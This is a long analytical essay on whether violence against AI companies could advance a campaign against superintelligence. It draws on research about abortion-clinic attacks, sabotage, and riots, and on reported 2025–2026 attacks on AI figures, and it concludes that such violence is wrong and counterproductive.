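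But most of the women went elsewhere for an abortion. Abortion rates rose in counties within 50 miles of an attack, which offset about two thirds of the fall, though the estimate is uncertain enough that it could have been all of it. Births to women living in the attacked counties rose by about 1 per cent between seven and 11 months after an attack and then returned to normal. Jacobson and Royer estimate that the violence led to about 5,700 additional births, equal to roughly a tenth of the fall in abortions in those counties. They conclude that the attackers failed to stop abortion and mainly changed where it took place.

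Someone who believes that abortion is murder would reply that the violence saved 5,700 lives and so did not fail. On that belief, futility is a weaker objection to the violence than some of the movement's own leaders supposed. Lawful action might still have saved more lives, or the violence might have led to more abortions elsewhere by discrediting the movement. Jacobson and Royer could not measure such a national effect, because they compared counties and removed any change that affected all of them.

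The violence also led to laws against the movement. An opponent of abortion shot and killed David Gunn, a doctor, outside a clinic in Pensacola in 1993. Largely in response, Congress passed the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act the next year, according to Smith College's *NOW & THEN*. According to Feminist Campus' *What You Need to Know*, the act punishes anyone who uses force or threats to interfere with access to a clinic, and several states passed similar laws. The act also punishes physical obstruction, so peaceful protesters who blocked a clinic door now risked federal charges. A similar law passed after an attack on an AI company could affect groups such as Stop AI, whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI.

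The effect of such laws depends on who enforces them. In 2025 President Trump pardoned 23 people who had been convicted under the act for invading or blocking clinics, and the Justice Department said that it would use the act to protect clinics only in "extraordinary circumstances", according to the National Abortion Federation's *2025 Violence & Disruption Report*. The movement's greatest victory also came through politics. Opponents of abortion spent decades electing politicians who would appoint judges likely to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had made abortion a constitutional right. The Supreme Court overturned it in 2022, with three judges appointed by Trump in the majority, and many states then banned abortion.

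### Whether local gains would help with AI

Attacks might frighten some AI researchers into resigning, as attacks and harassment frightened some abortion clinic workers. In a 2005 survey that Jacobson and Royer cite, 23 per cent of facilities had lost at least one employee that year because of violence, harassment or intimidation. But a local fall in AI research would not prevent extinction if the work continued elsewhere.

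AI work can also move more easily than abortion services. A woman seeking an abortion had to travel to a clinic, and births rose most where there were few other providers nearby. Although only a handful of companies lead the AI field, customers of one that is disrupted can switch to a rival's systems over the internet.

Local laws have the same weakness. Jacobson and Royer cite studies of laws requiring a parent's involvement in a minor's abortion, which reduced abortions within a state by 15 to 25 per cent. Births rose only slightly, if at all, apparently because many people travelled to other states for abortions. A California ban on AI research would have a similar problem. But unlike an act of violence, a state law can become a national law and then part of a treaty.

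Some opponents of data centres have purely local aims, which threats against a councillor could conceivably achieve. That is one reason to take such threats seriously. The threats would still be wrong, because voting for a building does not make a councillor liable to violence. They are also unnecessary, because residents have stopped many such projects by lawful means.

### Malm's case for sabotage

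Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar of climate politics, makes the best-known recent argument for destroying property in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021). HSToday quotes his call for "another stage beyond absolute non-violence". Despite the title, the book is mostly an argument about strategy and ethics. It opposes violence against people, and Malm regards damage to property as a much less serious kind of violence. His argument has four main steps:

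1. Climate campaigners have marched and petitioned for decades, while companies have continued to build things that burn fossil fuels.
2. Emissions kill people, so the owners' property rights should not protect the machines that produce them.
3. Movements that people now remember as peaceful, including those for women's votes in Britain and against apartheid in South Africa, had members who destroyed property, and this helped them win.
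4. Sabotage can make new investment in fossil fuels too risky and put pressure on governments to end it.

Malm thinks that only states can shut down the fossil fuel industry, and he wants sabotage to accompany a mass movement that forces them to act.

Malm's critics question his use of history. The British suffragettes smashed windows and burned empty buildings, but they suspended their campaign when war began in 1914, and women won the vote only in 1918. Historians still disagree about whether the destruction hastened or delayed this. The movements he admires also had very large peaceful wings, so their success does not show that sabotage caused it. Critics add that sabotage gives governments an excuse to prosecute peaceful campaigners and makes it harder to recruit ordinary people, who may fear prison or dislike destruction.

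Another objection is that saboteurs can't always keep people safe. In January 2026 the Volcano Group, a German anarchist network, cut off electricity to more than 45,000 homes and four hospitals in Berlin, according to HSToday. An attack like this endangers patients and elderly people who had no part in what the saboteurs opposed. Malm could answer that he wouldn't choose such a target, but people who accept his argument will choose their own, and some will be less careful.

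His argument is weaker still when applied to AI. The first step would need changing, because campaigners have pressed for limits on superintelligence for only a few years. The second step would justify damaging a data centre only if the computers in it were likely to cause a catastrophe, and most data centres run ordinary services as well as AI. Sabotage also can't make partial progress against superintelligence the way it might against emissions.

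Malm's fourth step, that sabotage would push governments to act, could also fail with AI because sabotage could make a treaty harder to enforce. Governments can enforce a treaty only if inspectors know where the most powerful computers are and can get into the buildings. Owners who fear sabotage have a reason to keep the locations secret and turn outsiders away, and governments that regard AI as vital to national security have a reason to help them.

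## How violence changes public support for a cause

People who want a treaty against superintelligence need the support of voters and politicians, so an attack that reduced public support would harm their cause even if it slowed one company down. Researchers have measured such losses of support in experiments, in surveys that were under way when a riot broke out, and in election results. Nearly all of this work concerns protests and riots, so it is only indirect evidence of how people would react to an attack on an executive.

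### What experiments find

In a typical experiment, people read about either a peaceful or a violent movement and then say how willing they would be to support it. *Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support* (Orazani, Tabri and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 16 studies with 4,598 participants. Nonviolent movements received more support than violent ones, with an effect size of *d* = 0.25. This is the difference between the two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. The effect is fairly small. The average person who read about a nonviolent movement was more supportive than about 60 per cent of those who read about a violent one, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

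This gap could arise because nonviolence attracts people, because violence repels them, or both. Most experiments can't distinguish these explanations because they have no control group to show how much support the movement would have had anyway, as Orazani and colleagues point out. In the studies with a control group, nonviolence raised people's willingness to help by 0.17. If nonviolence made no difference, chance would still produce a result at least this large about 9 per cent of the time. Violence changed willingness to help by −0.03, with plausible values from about −0.19 to 0.12.

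So violence may have slightly reduced support for these movements, slightly increased it, or made no difference. This doesn't prove that violence backfires or that it is harmless. The result is more useful for judging the fifth premise of the argument for violence, that no less harmful course would work as well. If peaceful action wins some support and violence wins none, peaceful action is the better way to win support, even if violence doesn't backfire.

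Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2018), in *Does Violent Protest Backfire?*, found clearer signs of harm. They asked 800 people to read about a confrontation between white nationalists and anti-racist protesters, modelled on recent clashes in the United States. When the anti-racists used violence, readers thought them less reasonable, identified with them less, and supported them less. Stanford News (2018) reported that this violence increased support for the white nationalists in some cases. Violence by the white nationalists had little effect on readers' views, because readers already thought them extremely unreasonable.

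If the same pattern holds for AI, campaigners whom the public respects would lose the most from violence. Violence might also win sympathy for the companies they oppose. An extremist whom everyone already despises has less to lose, which may be one reason such a person is a poor judge of how much everyone else would lose.

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on protests that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both, such as blocking highways and damaging property. The causes ranged from animal rights to opposition to abortion. People supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme. The last three experiments also examined why. People thought the extreme actions were immoral, felt less emotional connection to the movement, and so identified with it less.

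These findings count against some peaceful protests too. Orazani and colleagues classify a roadblock as nonviolent, but drivers stuck behind it may still resent the protesters. A group that blocks the doors of an AI company could lose support in the same way. But an attack on a person is more harmful than a blockade that injures no one, and easier to condemn.

In three experiments reported in *Third Parties Are Supportive of Social Movement's Use of Violence*, by Orazani, Wohl and Leidner, people were more willing to support a movement's violence if the movement had tried nonviolence first and failed. Two of the experiments were about an imaginary movement in Bhutan, and the third was about an imaginary movement in the United Kingdom. An attack meant to prevent an AI catastrophe might not gain the same support, even if governments had kept ignoring warnings about AI. The researchers told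 participants that nonviolence had failed, but people reading about a real attack would have to be persuaded of it, and most of them don't share the attacker's fear of AI.

### The Barcelona riots of 2016

People's answers about an imaginary movement may not match their reactions to a real one. In May 2016, riots broke out in Barcelona while researchers were conducting a face-to-face survey there. *If a Fight Starts, Watch the Crowd* (Muñoz and Anduiza, 2019) compares people interviewed before the riots with people interviewed afterwards.

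The survey measured sympathy for 15-M, a Spanish movement against austerity and political corruption that began with huge, peaceful occupations of city squares in 2011. One of its local groups met in a former bank that squatters had taken over. When police evicted the squatters, protests grew into several nights of rioting, with burning barricades and dozens of injuries. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who sympathised with 15-M fell from 65 per cent before the riots to 55 per cent afterwards. After adjusting for differences between the people surveyed before and after the riots, Muñoz and Anduiza estimated the drop at about 12 percentage points.

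They used people's votes at the previous general election to estimate how sympathetic each group had been to 15-M beforehand.

| Likely attitude to 15-M before the riots | Estimated change in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Core supporters | −6.8 |
| Weak supporters | −15.5 |
| Opponents | −13 |
| Non-aligned | −15.5 |

Support fell most among people a movement has to win over to gain a majority. Core supporters changed their minds least, so activists who talk mainly to one another would probably underestimate the damage.

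The estimate combines the effect of the riots with the effects of the eviction, the police response and politicians' statements. The fall in support also took several days to appear, which suggests that people may have been reacting partly to the argument that followed. A combined estimate is still useful for predicting the effect of an attack over AI, because such an attack would also bring arrests, news coverage and statements from politicians. Muñoz and Anduiza found no sign that support recovered before the survey ended, which was too soon to show whether the loss lasted.

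### The American election of 1968

Violence may also have helped decide a presidential election. Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examines Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In presidential elections, the Democrats, by then the party more closely associated with civil rights, gained 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in counties near nonviolent protests and lost votes in counties near violent ones.

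However, the places where violent protests broke out may already have been turning against the Democrats. To separate the effect of the violence from such trends, Wasow compared counties by their rainfall after the assassination of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968, when 137 violent protests broke out across the country, nearly all within a week. Rain tends to keep people off the streets, but a wet week in April should not otherwise affect how a county votes in November. Comparing wetter and drier counties can therefore show how the violence affected the vote.

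In counties that were at least 90 per cent white, Wasow estimates that nearby violence cut the Democratic vote by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points. Simpler comparisons that did not use rainfall gave a loss of 1.6 to 1.8 points. Rain in April before King's death had no clear relationship with the vote, and neither did rain later in the month, when there were few protests. This makes it less likely that some other difference between rainier and drier counties explains the result.

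Wasow then simulated the election 10,000 times as if neither the assassination nor the violence had happened. The Democratic candidate, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about 75 per cent of the simulations. Wasow assumed that Humphrey had lost about two points in each affected county because of the violence and that Nixon had gained them. The race was so close that a small error in either assumption could change the result, so it is less certain that the violence elected Nixon than that it lost the Democrats votes.

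*Do protests work?*, a review by a donor to the campaign group PauseAI, rates Wasow's rainfall evidence on violence as medium in quality and the evidence on nonviolence as low, because the latter lacks anything like random assignment. The review also notes that rainfall studies will overstate the certainty of their results if they treat neighbouring counties as independent evidence, since those counties tend to get the same rain.

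Wasow's figures also may not apply directly to AI. His data include more than 750 protests that turned violent, and he accepts that fewer might have had a different effect or none. A single attack on an AI company might not change enough votes to measure. White voters' hostility to Black protesters probably also made their reaction stronger. The political scientist Ryan Enos adds, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, that the riots came when racial tension was near its peak and destroyed far more than recent unrest has.

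### Los Angeles in 1992

A later riot seems to have helped the rioters' cause. Wasow cites research by Enos, Kaufman and Sands on the Los Angeles riot, in which 54 people died. It followed the acquittal of four police officers whom a bystander had filmed beating Rodney King, a Black motorist. About a month later, Californians voted on funding for public schools, which many people saw as a way to help poor Black neighbourhoods, and for universities, which had less to do with the rioters' grievances.

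Enos and colleagues compared these votes with similar ones in 1990. In the part of Los Angeles they studied, support for school funding rose by about five percentage points relative to support for university funding. The rise was about seven points among Black voters and three among white voters, and was greater nearer to where the riot had started. Other large California counties, where people had seen the same video and followed the same trial, showed almost no change.

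The riot seems to have worked mainly by bringing sympathetic people to the polls. Surveys found no shift in Black residents' views on education spending, but many people registered to vote afterwards. In a related argument about the London riots of 2011, *How urban riots influence political behavior* suggests that riots can make the wider public aware of a minority's problems and lead more people to vote for candidates who might address them.

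This happened without most people approving of the violence. In a national survey at the time, only 17 per cent of white respondents and 35 per cent of Black respondents said that anger over the verdict justified it. Yet in another survey, 65 per cent of Americans agreed that the violence had made it more urgent to address poverty. A poll showing that most people condemn an attack is therefore not enough to tell whether the attack will harm the attacker's cause.

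This is the best evidence that violence can increase support for a policy, but the Los Angeles riots differed from an attack over AI in several ways. Everyone could watch the video of the beating, so voters did not have to take the rioters' word for their complaint. Superintelligence is a forecast, and burning a house does not make the forecast more credible. Los Angeles also had a large community that shared the rioters' grievances and could turn out to vote on a measure that addressed them. Most people who fear extinction from AI do not need an attack to remind them of the danger, and many would spend their time denying any involvement in the attack.

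The Los Angeles and 1968 results can both be right. Enos and colleagues measured local votes on school spending, while Wasow measured support for a party over a much wider area. A riot could persuade people nearby to pay for schools and people farther away to vote for a candidate who promised law and order. Supporters of a treaty would need to worry about the wider reaction, because a local gain in San Francisco could not win a vote in the US Senate.

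### What the news reports

Violence attracts attention, which might seem useful to people who think the public is ignoring a danger. Wasow found that The New York Times published more and longer articles about violent protests than about nonviolent ones, and placed those articles closer to the front page, even after he accounted for how violent the police had been.

Wasow compared more than 3,000 articles on 500 protests and found that coverage of violent and nonviolent protests focused on different things. The word "march" was about two and a half times as common in coverage of nonviolent protests, while "shot" was about three times as common in coverage of violent ones. When articles about nonviolent protests mentioned a store, it was often the target of a boycott or sit-in. About three quarters of the articles that mentioned a store after a violent protest also used the word "riot".

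Speeches in Congress about riots also usually followed outbreaks of violence, and a week after King's death Congress passed a civil rights act that included an anti-riot measure backed by conservatives. Public concern about crime and disorder rose along with the violence, but Wasow's statistical tests did not show that violence in one month predicted concern in the next. He suggests that monthly polls may have been too infrequent to detect such a link.

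Peaceful protesters could get attention and sympathy, particularly when the police attacked them. Newspapers then tended to write about rights, even though the scenes were violent. But when someone attacks an AI executive, the rights at stake are the executive's, and reporters have good reason to write about the victim, the weapon and the trial.

Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, makes a fair objection to the experiments on this point. Every participant reads about the protest, whether moderate or extreme. In reality, far more people hear about an extreme protest, so it could gain more support overall even if it persuades a smaller share of the people who hear about it.

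Whether publicity from a protest helps a cause depends on whether the average person who hears about it becomes more or less sympathetic. Suppose a march reaches one million people and wins over 2 per cent of them, gaining 20,000 supporters, while a blockade reaches ten million and wins over 0.5 per cent, gaining 50,000. If an attack reaches 50 million people and loses the support of 0.5 per cent, the cause loses 250,000 supporters, and more publicity makes the loss larger. Attention can still be worth some unpopularity when hardly anybody has heard of an issue, but more people have heard of the risk of extinction from AI now than a decade ago.

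### Whether an extreme wing helps the moderates

Even an unpopular attack might help more moderate campaigners through the radical flank effect, the influence of a movement's extreme wing on support for its moderates. Extremists could make the moderates look reasonable, or lead a government to negotiate with the moderates before things get worse. But they could also reduce support for the moderates if people blame the whole movement for the violence.

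"Radical" can describe what people want or how they try to get it. According to Waging Nonviolence (2017), Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock separated the two by studying violent flanks specifically. The distinction matters for AI because a person can campaign peacefully for a radical aim, such as a permanent worldwide ban, or use a violent method for a modest one, such as threatening an executive to get a safety audit.

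Some evidence suggests that a radical wing can help a movement. Muñoz and Anduiza cite research by Herbert Haines that linked radical wings to more successful fundraising, and other research that linked them to progress in a campaign. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found in one experiment that violence reduced a group's support. They later found that a faction's radical tactics could increase support for a moderate faction of the same movement, because the moderates looked less radical by comparison. These two findings are compatible, since the extremists can lose support while the moderates gain it.

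The comparison helps only if people can tell the factions apart. Politicians and activists usually can, but Muñoz and Anduiza doubt that the average citizen knows a movement well enough. In Barcelona, rioting over one squat reduced support for the whole 15-M movement, which had been largely peaceful for five years. Support also fell for the movement most closely related to 15-M, but not for unrelated ones. This is fairly direct evidence of guilt by association. *You can't trust violence* gives an example from environmentalism, where a few activists injured people by methods such as driving spikes into trees, and the word "ecoterrorist" became attached to an overwhelmingly nonviolent movement.

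People who fear AI are especially exposed to this, because an attacker and a peaceful campaigner may give the same reason for their actions. The campaigner can immediately and sincerely condemn the attack, but much of the public will be hearing about both for the first time. In an experiment, by contrast, researchers can explain in a few sentences that the moderate group is separate and nonviolent.

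Studies of disruptive climate protests in the United Kingdom don't show that violence would be harmless to a cause, though some people use them to argue that extreme tactics do no harm. *Protest movements*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a survey in which only 18 per cent of people supported the protests but support for climate policies did not fall measurably. Those protesters annoyed people without trying to injure them. Voters who agree with protesters about the climate may forgive a traffic jam but not an attempted murder.

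Researchers have not tested whether moderate campaigns would benefit from the contrast with radicals after an attack on a named person and their family. The closest evidence comes from movements with an armed wing. Muñoz and Anduiza summarise the work of Chenoweth and Schock, among others, as finding that armed flanks may bring short-term advantages but seem counterproductive in the long run. If moderate campaigns do benefit from a contrast, people who sit in the doorway of an AI company can already provide it without hurting anyone.

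### Intimidation and missing studies

Critics of this research object that it leaves out fear. People who read about a violent group in an experiment are in no danger from it. In a real conflict, a violent group might frighten its critics into silence, or make people angry at the government for failing to stop the disorder. If so, asking people whether they approve of violence would miss much of what violence achieves.

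This is a limitation of the experiments, but it applies less to votes. Ballots are secret, so white Americans in 1968 could punish the Democrats for the riots without telling anybody, and fear may have been why they did. Intimidation also requires a group that can keep punishing people who speak out, which a lone attacker in prison cannot do. Silence would be of little use to campaigners who want a treaty, because they need legislators to argue for it in public. That is harder if the subject has become dangerous to discuss or if supporting a treaty looks like giving in to threats.

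Another objection is that scholars may not want to write papers showing that violence works, and journals may not want to publish them. There is some evidence of such a bias. Orazani and colleagues found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, so the true advantage of nonviolence over violence is probably smaller than 0.25.

But journals have published contrary findings despite the bias. The American Political Science Review published both Wasow's paper and the one on Los Angeles, and other journals have published evidence that terrorism won concessions for African rebels and changed Israeli opinion about giving up territory.

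## The attacks over AI since 2025 and what followed them

Attacks over AI have been too few for the kind of statistics that researchers have on riots and elections, but there have been enough since late 2025 to compare some predictions about violence with what happened. Only some of the people involved seem to have feared extinction. Others objected to a data centre in their area, and in several cases nobody has established a motive.

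### Fear of extinction

In November 2025 Stop AI expelled one of its founders, Sam Kirchner, who had earlier planned to defend his peaceful blockades of OpenAI in court. The group said he had assaulted a member who refused him access to its money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. Its members feared he might get a weapon and use it against people working on superintelligence, so they warned the police. On 21 November OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because of a reported threat. The claims about Kirchner are Stop AI's accusations, not a court's findings. If they are true, he gave up on nonviolence only about a year after the group announced its first sit-in.

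Sam Altman's home was firebombed on 10 April 2026. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old community college student from Texas who worked part-time at a pizzeria. In *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) alleges that he threw a firebomb at Altman's property before dawn and set fire to a gate. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and told security staff that he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. No one was hurt.

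According to Villalobos, officers found a three-part document on Moreno-Gama. One part was about "our impending extinction" and the risk from AI. Another said that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that he had to lead by example if he was going to urge others to kill. The last was a letter telling Altman that, if he lived, he should take it as a sign from the divine and redeem himself. If Moreno-Gama wrote the document, fear of extinction was at least part of his motive. But the prosecutors' test for domestic terrorism is whether he meant to change public policy, and the passages that Villalobos quotes contain no demand for a law or a treaty, which may make that harder to show.

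The federal charge of attempting to destroy property with explosives carries between five and 20 years in prison. The other federal charge, possession of an unregistered firearm, applies to the firebombing because federal law counts an incendiary device as a firearm. The state charges are more serious and include two counts of attempted murder. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) alleges that he intended to kill a man who lived in the house and anyone else who was there.

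The defence disputes this account. At the first hearing, on 14 April, the public defender Diamond Ward called the case "a property crime at best" and said her client had been in an acute mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The judge considered him a danger to the public and kept him in custody. On 5 May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, Newsday (2026) reported. His parents said he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems, while the district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, called the incident a "targeted attack", according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*.

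The latest reported hearing took place on 8 July. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants receive treatment instead of being prosecuted. Ward said the defence was not seeking diversion for now. She also said Moreno-Gama had acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now being treated. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing, which decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial, for 19 August. Moreno-Gama remains presumed innocent.

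Psychosis and fear of AI can both help explain the same attack. Many healthy people fear AI, and illness could have led someone who shared that fear to think an attack made sense. Or the person could have fixed on some other fear if AI had not been in the news. A trial may never settle which of these is closer to the truth.

### Data centres and unclear motives

On 6 April, four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots into the home of Indianapolis councillor Ron Gibson. Gibson had supported a data centre project, and the attacker left a note that read "no data centers", according to Fortune (2026). Nothing in the note suggests a fear of superintelligence.

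None of these attacks appears to have been about jobs, which is a little surprising because job losses are one of the most common complaints about AI. In another article that month, Fortune (2026) reported that executives had spent years citing AI as a reason for cutting staff and that the public seemed to believe them, although economists dispute how much AI has weakened the job market for graduates.

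Other incidents are harder to interpret. On 15 April a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby, showed a guard an envelope with an executive's name on it, and said he needed to warn someone that the executive was "going to be killed". He may have been making a threat or sincerely trying to warn of one. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. The Wall Street Journal described it in July, and the forum thread *Public AI Blow Back* reproduces the passage.

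In August The San Francisco Standard reported that Anthropic had told police about a man who wrote to its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The man told the newspaper that he had been joking. A count of threats against AI companies that includes all cases like this will make the danger look larger than a count limited to people who meant it.

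Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks the April firebombing was one more step in an escalation that has gone on quietly for about fifteen years (*A Silent Escalation*, 2026). In the same few days, saboteurs in France allegedly cut the power to armament factories near Bourges, and Italian police detained a man in Rome who was allegedly planning attacks inspired by Kaczynski, the Unabomber. The detained man reportedly ran an Instagram page with more than 200,000 followers. But Lubrano says nobody has built a comprehensive worldwide database of such attacks, so it is difficult to know how fast they are increasing.

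It is also unclear whether someone who fears extinction belongs in this history. Lubrano describes anti-technology extremism as an ideology whose ultimate goal is to eradicate technology, which its followers regard as a single "mega-machine". A person can want superintelligence banned and still value computers, vaccines and air travel. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), by Jordyn Abrams, uses a broader category. It includes people who want to destroy only one technology, such as AI, and also neo-Nazis and others who borrow complaints about technology for a different cause. In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, McCabe (2026) asks whether fears about AI could become a terrorist cause. That seems a better question for the Altman case, because a broad category of "anti-tech" violence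 would group it with attacks by people who want to end industrial society.

### Praise for the attack

Leading campaigners condemned the firebombing. The Dossier acknowledged this, though it blamed their ideas for the attack. Some people online praised the attack, and Lubrano quotes one who wrote that it "should be a nightly occurrence". The Week's *AI* reports that some activists called Moreno-Gama a hero and compared him with Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare. Moreno-Gama himself had posted about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs".

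A few posts can't show how many people agreed with them, but they still matter because an attack can inspire others even if nearly everyone condemns it. Lubrano worries about imitators for this reason and notes that Moreno-Gama reportedly took inspiration from Mangione.

Some of the praise had nothing to do with extinction. One Reddit user quoted in The Week expected more violence if the "commoditization of what it means to be human" continued. Others seem to have admired an attack on a rich and powerful man. These sympathisers read their own grievances into the attack, much as Abrahms's research on terrorism would suggest. An attacker who hoped to make people think about superintelligence would have failed even with these admirers.

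### Whether warnings of extinction are to blame

Supporters of the technology industry accused people who warn of extinction of having helped to incite the attack. The accusation is legally weak. Under the Supreme Court's 1969 ruling in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, American governments may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A warning that AI may kill everyone within a decade does not advocate breaking any law, unlike a document that urges readers to kill executives and gives their addresses.

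But people can be partly responsible for an attack without being guilty of incitement. If you warn millions of people that a few companies may kill their children, you can foresee that one or two of those people may react violently. A critic who thinks the danger is imaginary will conclude that the warning does only harm. If the danger is real, however, keeping quiet could lead to far more deaths than any attack. People who disagree about whether AI is dangerous are therefore unlikely to agree about who is to blame.

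Abrams cites a study that found a "robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. This is some evidence that frightening people about technology does harm. But fear of technology includes fear of surveillance and unemployment as well as extinction, and people who distrust every institution may be more likely both to fear technology and to approve of violence. Few people who tell pollsters they approve of political violence commit any.

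The industry's leaders have given the same warning. Altman and Amodei both signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, so if warning the public is incitement, they are guilty of it too. Their warnings may be more persuasive than a campaigner's, because people expect a company to play down the dangers of its product. Executives usually add that their company is working to make AI safe, which may reassure some listeners but make others angrier, since it means the company is taking the risk knowingly.

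Amodei wrote in August 2026 that he did not think his warnings or those of other AI leaders were the main cause of the public's negative view of AI. He called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry. He was writing about public opinion, not violence, but campaigners could defend themselves in much the same way, by arguing that someone who already believes powerful people are always out to cheat them needs little encouragement from a campaigner to hate an AI executive.

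After the attack, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, criticised both extremes of opinion about AI. Fortune (2026) quotes him contrasting people who think AI will let everyone live in a beachside home with "doomers", who he said have a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity". That is a poor description of the doomers, most of whom think that humanity is worth saving and that AI is the problem. OpenAI can reasonably ask its critics to avoid hateful language about its employees, but it can't expect them to stop describing a danger that its own chief executive has described.

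A movement owes some care to the people its followers might hurt, and Stop AI's treatment of Kirchner is an example. By its own account, the group expelled him, kept the money out of his reach and told the police, although he was a founder and the news was bound to be embarrassing. Its members could do this because they knew him. A campaign can't do this with a stranger who reads its website alone, so it has to take more care over what it publishes. It can say how uncertain the forecasts are and explain what a frightened person can lawfully do. It should also condemn violence as wrong, not merely ineffective, because a reader might think they had found a violent plan that would work.

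No movement can guarantee that a disturbed person will never commit violence in its name. The people who taunted believers in AI catastrophe for not using violence also took a risk, because such a person might have believed them.

### How the police responded

Police had begun to watch critics of AI before the April attacks. Sledge and Biddle (2026), in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*, describe a December 2025 bulletin from a fusion centre, an office where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence. The centre's analysts, who work inside the Philadelphia Police Department, thought violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" data centres, but conceded that they had no specific information about any plan to do so in the area.

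The bulletin's evidence included an anonymous post about wanting to burn down data centres, a Facebook meme, and references to the revolt against thinking machines in the science fiction novel *Dune*. It also listed "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning protest protected by the Constitution, as an indicator of risk from extremists. The bulletin went to police agencies across the country. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer, told The Intercept that local communities had raised legitimate and popular concerns.

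In May 2026 WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and fusion centres. Its article, *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows*, says analysts in New York expected that AI might cause large protests over the next five years, and that these could turn into civil unrest and "anti-tech violent extremist activity". Neither the FBI nor the department lists that category in any public guide to extremism. Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* describes a bulletin in Virginia about conspiracy theorists who might spy on technology sites.

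The April attacks did not cause all of this. The Philadelphia bulletin came four months before them, and WIRED links the wider effort to a presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism, according to Information for Practice's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows*. But the Philadelphia analysts had based their prediction of violence on memes and novels, and a few months later someone shot at a councillor's home over a data centre. Officials who want to monitor protesters can now cite an actual shooting and fire.

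The government has also pressured AI's critics for reasons unrelated to violence. In September 2026 President Trump called opposition to AI a conspiracy that began in China, and the Justice Department warned that people who further a foreign power's goals in "any public activity" may have to register with the government. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, thinks the warning was aimed at opponents of AI, although the department named no particular protest. The department would probably have issued the warning even if there had been no attacks.

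### How the companies responded

The reporter Daniel Boguslaw wrote in The American Prospect in September 2026 that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose the rapid development of AI. He relied mainly on a job advertisement for an analyst to investigate threats including terrorism, crime and "activism", and on a podcast interview with members of Anthropic's security staff. In the interview, a security manager said the goal was to move from reacting to incidents to predicting and preventing them, which Boguslaw calls a "pre-crime" approach. Anthropic did not respond to his request for comment.

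The podcast dates from 2025, so Anthropic was following protests before the attack on Altman's home. It has since begun to report threats to the police routinely. Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks worrying behaviour over time to notice when someone becomes more dangerous. The Journal also found that Anthropic's security team had been tracking several of the people involved in incidents before they went to the police. If that is right, the monitoring has identified some people who caused real concern. Anthropic can also hardly ignore threats after the home of a rival's chief executive was firebombed.

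Listing "activism" among dangers is a problem because an analyst paid to find threats may come to see a planned march as one. The marchers have no way of knowing what the company has recorded about them or told the police. Anthropic reported the man who wrote to Claude about a rifle but, citing its own policy, would not show the police his messages. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* quotes a legal expert who thinks that as AI companies become more hated, they will face more pressure to report people, including some they know should not be targets.

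Industry groups have also asked the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a category that covers dams, nuclear plants and hospitals. Boguslaw (2026) reports in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that the designation would let AI companies and federal agencies exchange more information about American citizens. His sources expect the main result to be more surveillance of critics. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, supports the designation, arguing that so many essential services now depend on AI that losing it would do great damage. Attacks make this argument more likely to succeed, though it does not depend on them.

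The designation could also bring damage to an empty data centre more clearly under the homeland security definition of terrorism, which mentions critical infrastructure.

### Treating critics as extremists

Lubrano wants better protection for executives, researchers and infrastructure, and wants the police to dismantle terrorist networks. But he warns governments and companies not to treat people who lawfully call for regulation as extremists. He argues that ignoring or repressing their concerns could deepen their grievances and make violence more likely, and that calling opposition to technology a security threat supports what the most radical factions already say. He would prefer officials and companies to negotiate with these critics, including those who fear extinction.

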